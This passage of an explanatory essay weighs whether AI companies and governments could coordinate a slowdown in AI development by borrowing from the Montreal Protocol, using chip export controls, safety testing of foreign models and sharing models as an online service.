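A joint slowdown might even increase the leading AI companies' profits. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news outlet Semafor, points out that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so companies that spent less on the race would find it easier to make money. Much of the loss would fall on suppliers such as the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

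The limits could still be a good idea despite this. DuPont hoped to gain from the end of CFCs, and its support helped the Montreal Protocol. However, replacing CFCs protected the ozone layer regardless of who profited, while an agreement among AI companies could reduce competition without making anyone safer if, for instance, they spent the extra time on marketing. Outside checks on how companies use a delay therefore matter as much as its length.

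### What could be borrowed from Montreal

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the nearest equivalent for AI is denying such countries advanced chips. In Barrett's model, such a penalty works only if enough countries impose it. That condition is easier to meet for chips than for most goods, because only a few countries can make the most advanced ones. Amodei supports tighter export controls, along with limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres.

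A country could escape Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty, whereas China cannot get American chips by agreeing to slow down. Export controls may make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they give China no reason to join one. Offering chips in exchange for limits would give China a reason, but the chips would also help it catch up if it cheated.

Governments could also deny customers to outsiders. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models, mainly to protect American companies from competition. Anthropic opposes the ban and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from. The tests are closer to Montreal's approach, because a foreign developer could keep access to the market by meeting the standard. They would have less effect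 on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

The Montreal Protocol also had a fund that helped poorer countries switch to substitutes. In an AI agreement, countries with the best models could share them with countries that agree not to build their own. Supplying the models as an online service would be safer than handing over copies, since the supplier could cut off a country that broke the agreement. But this would also make the offer less attractive, because a country that depended on foreign AI could lose access in a dispute about something else.
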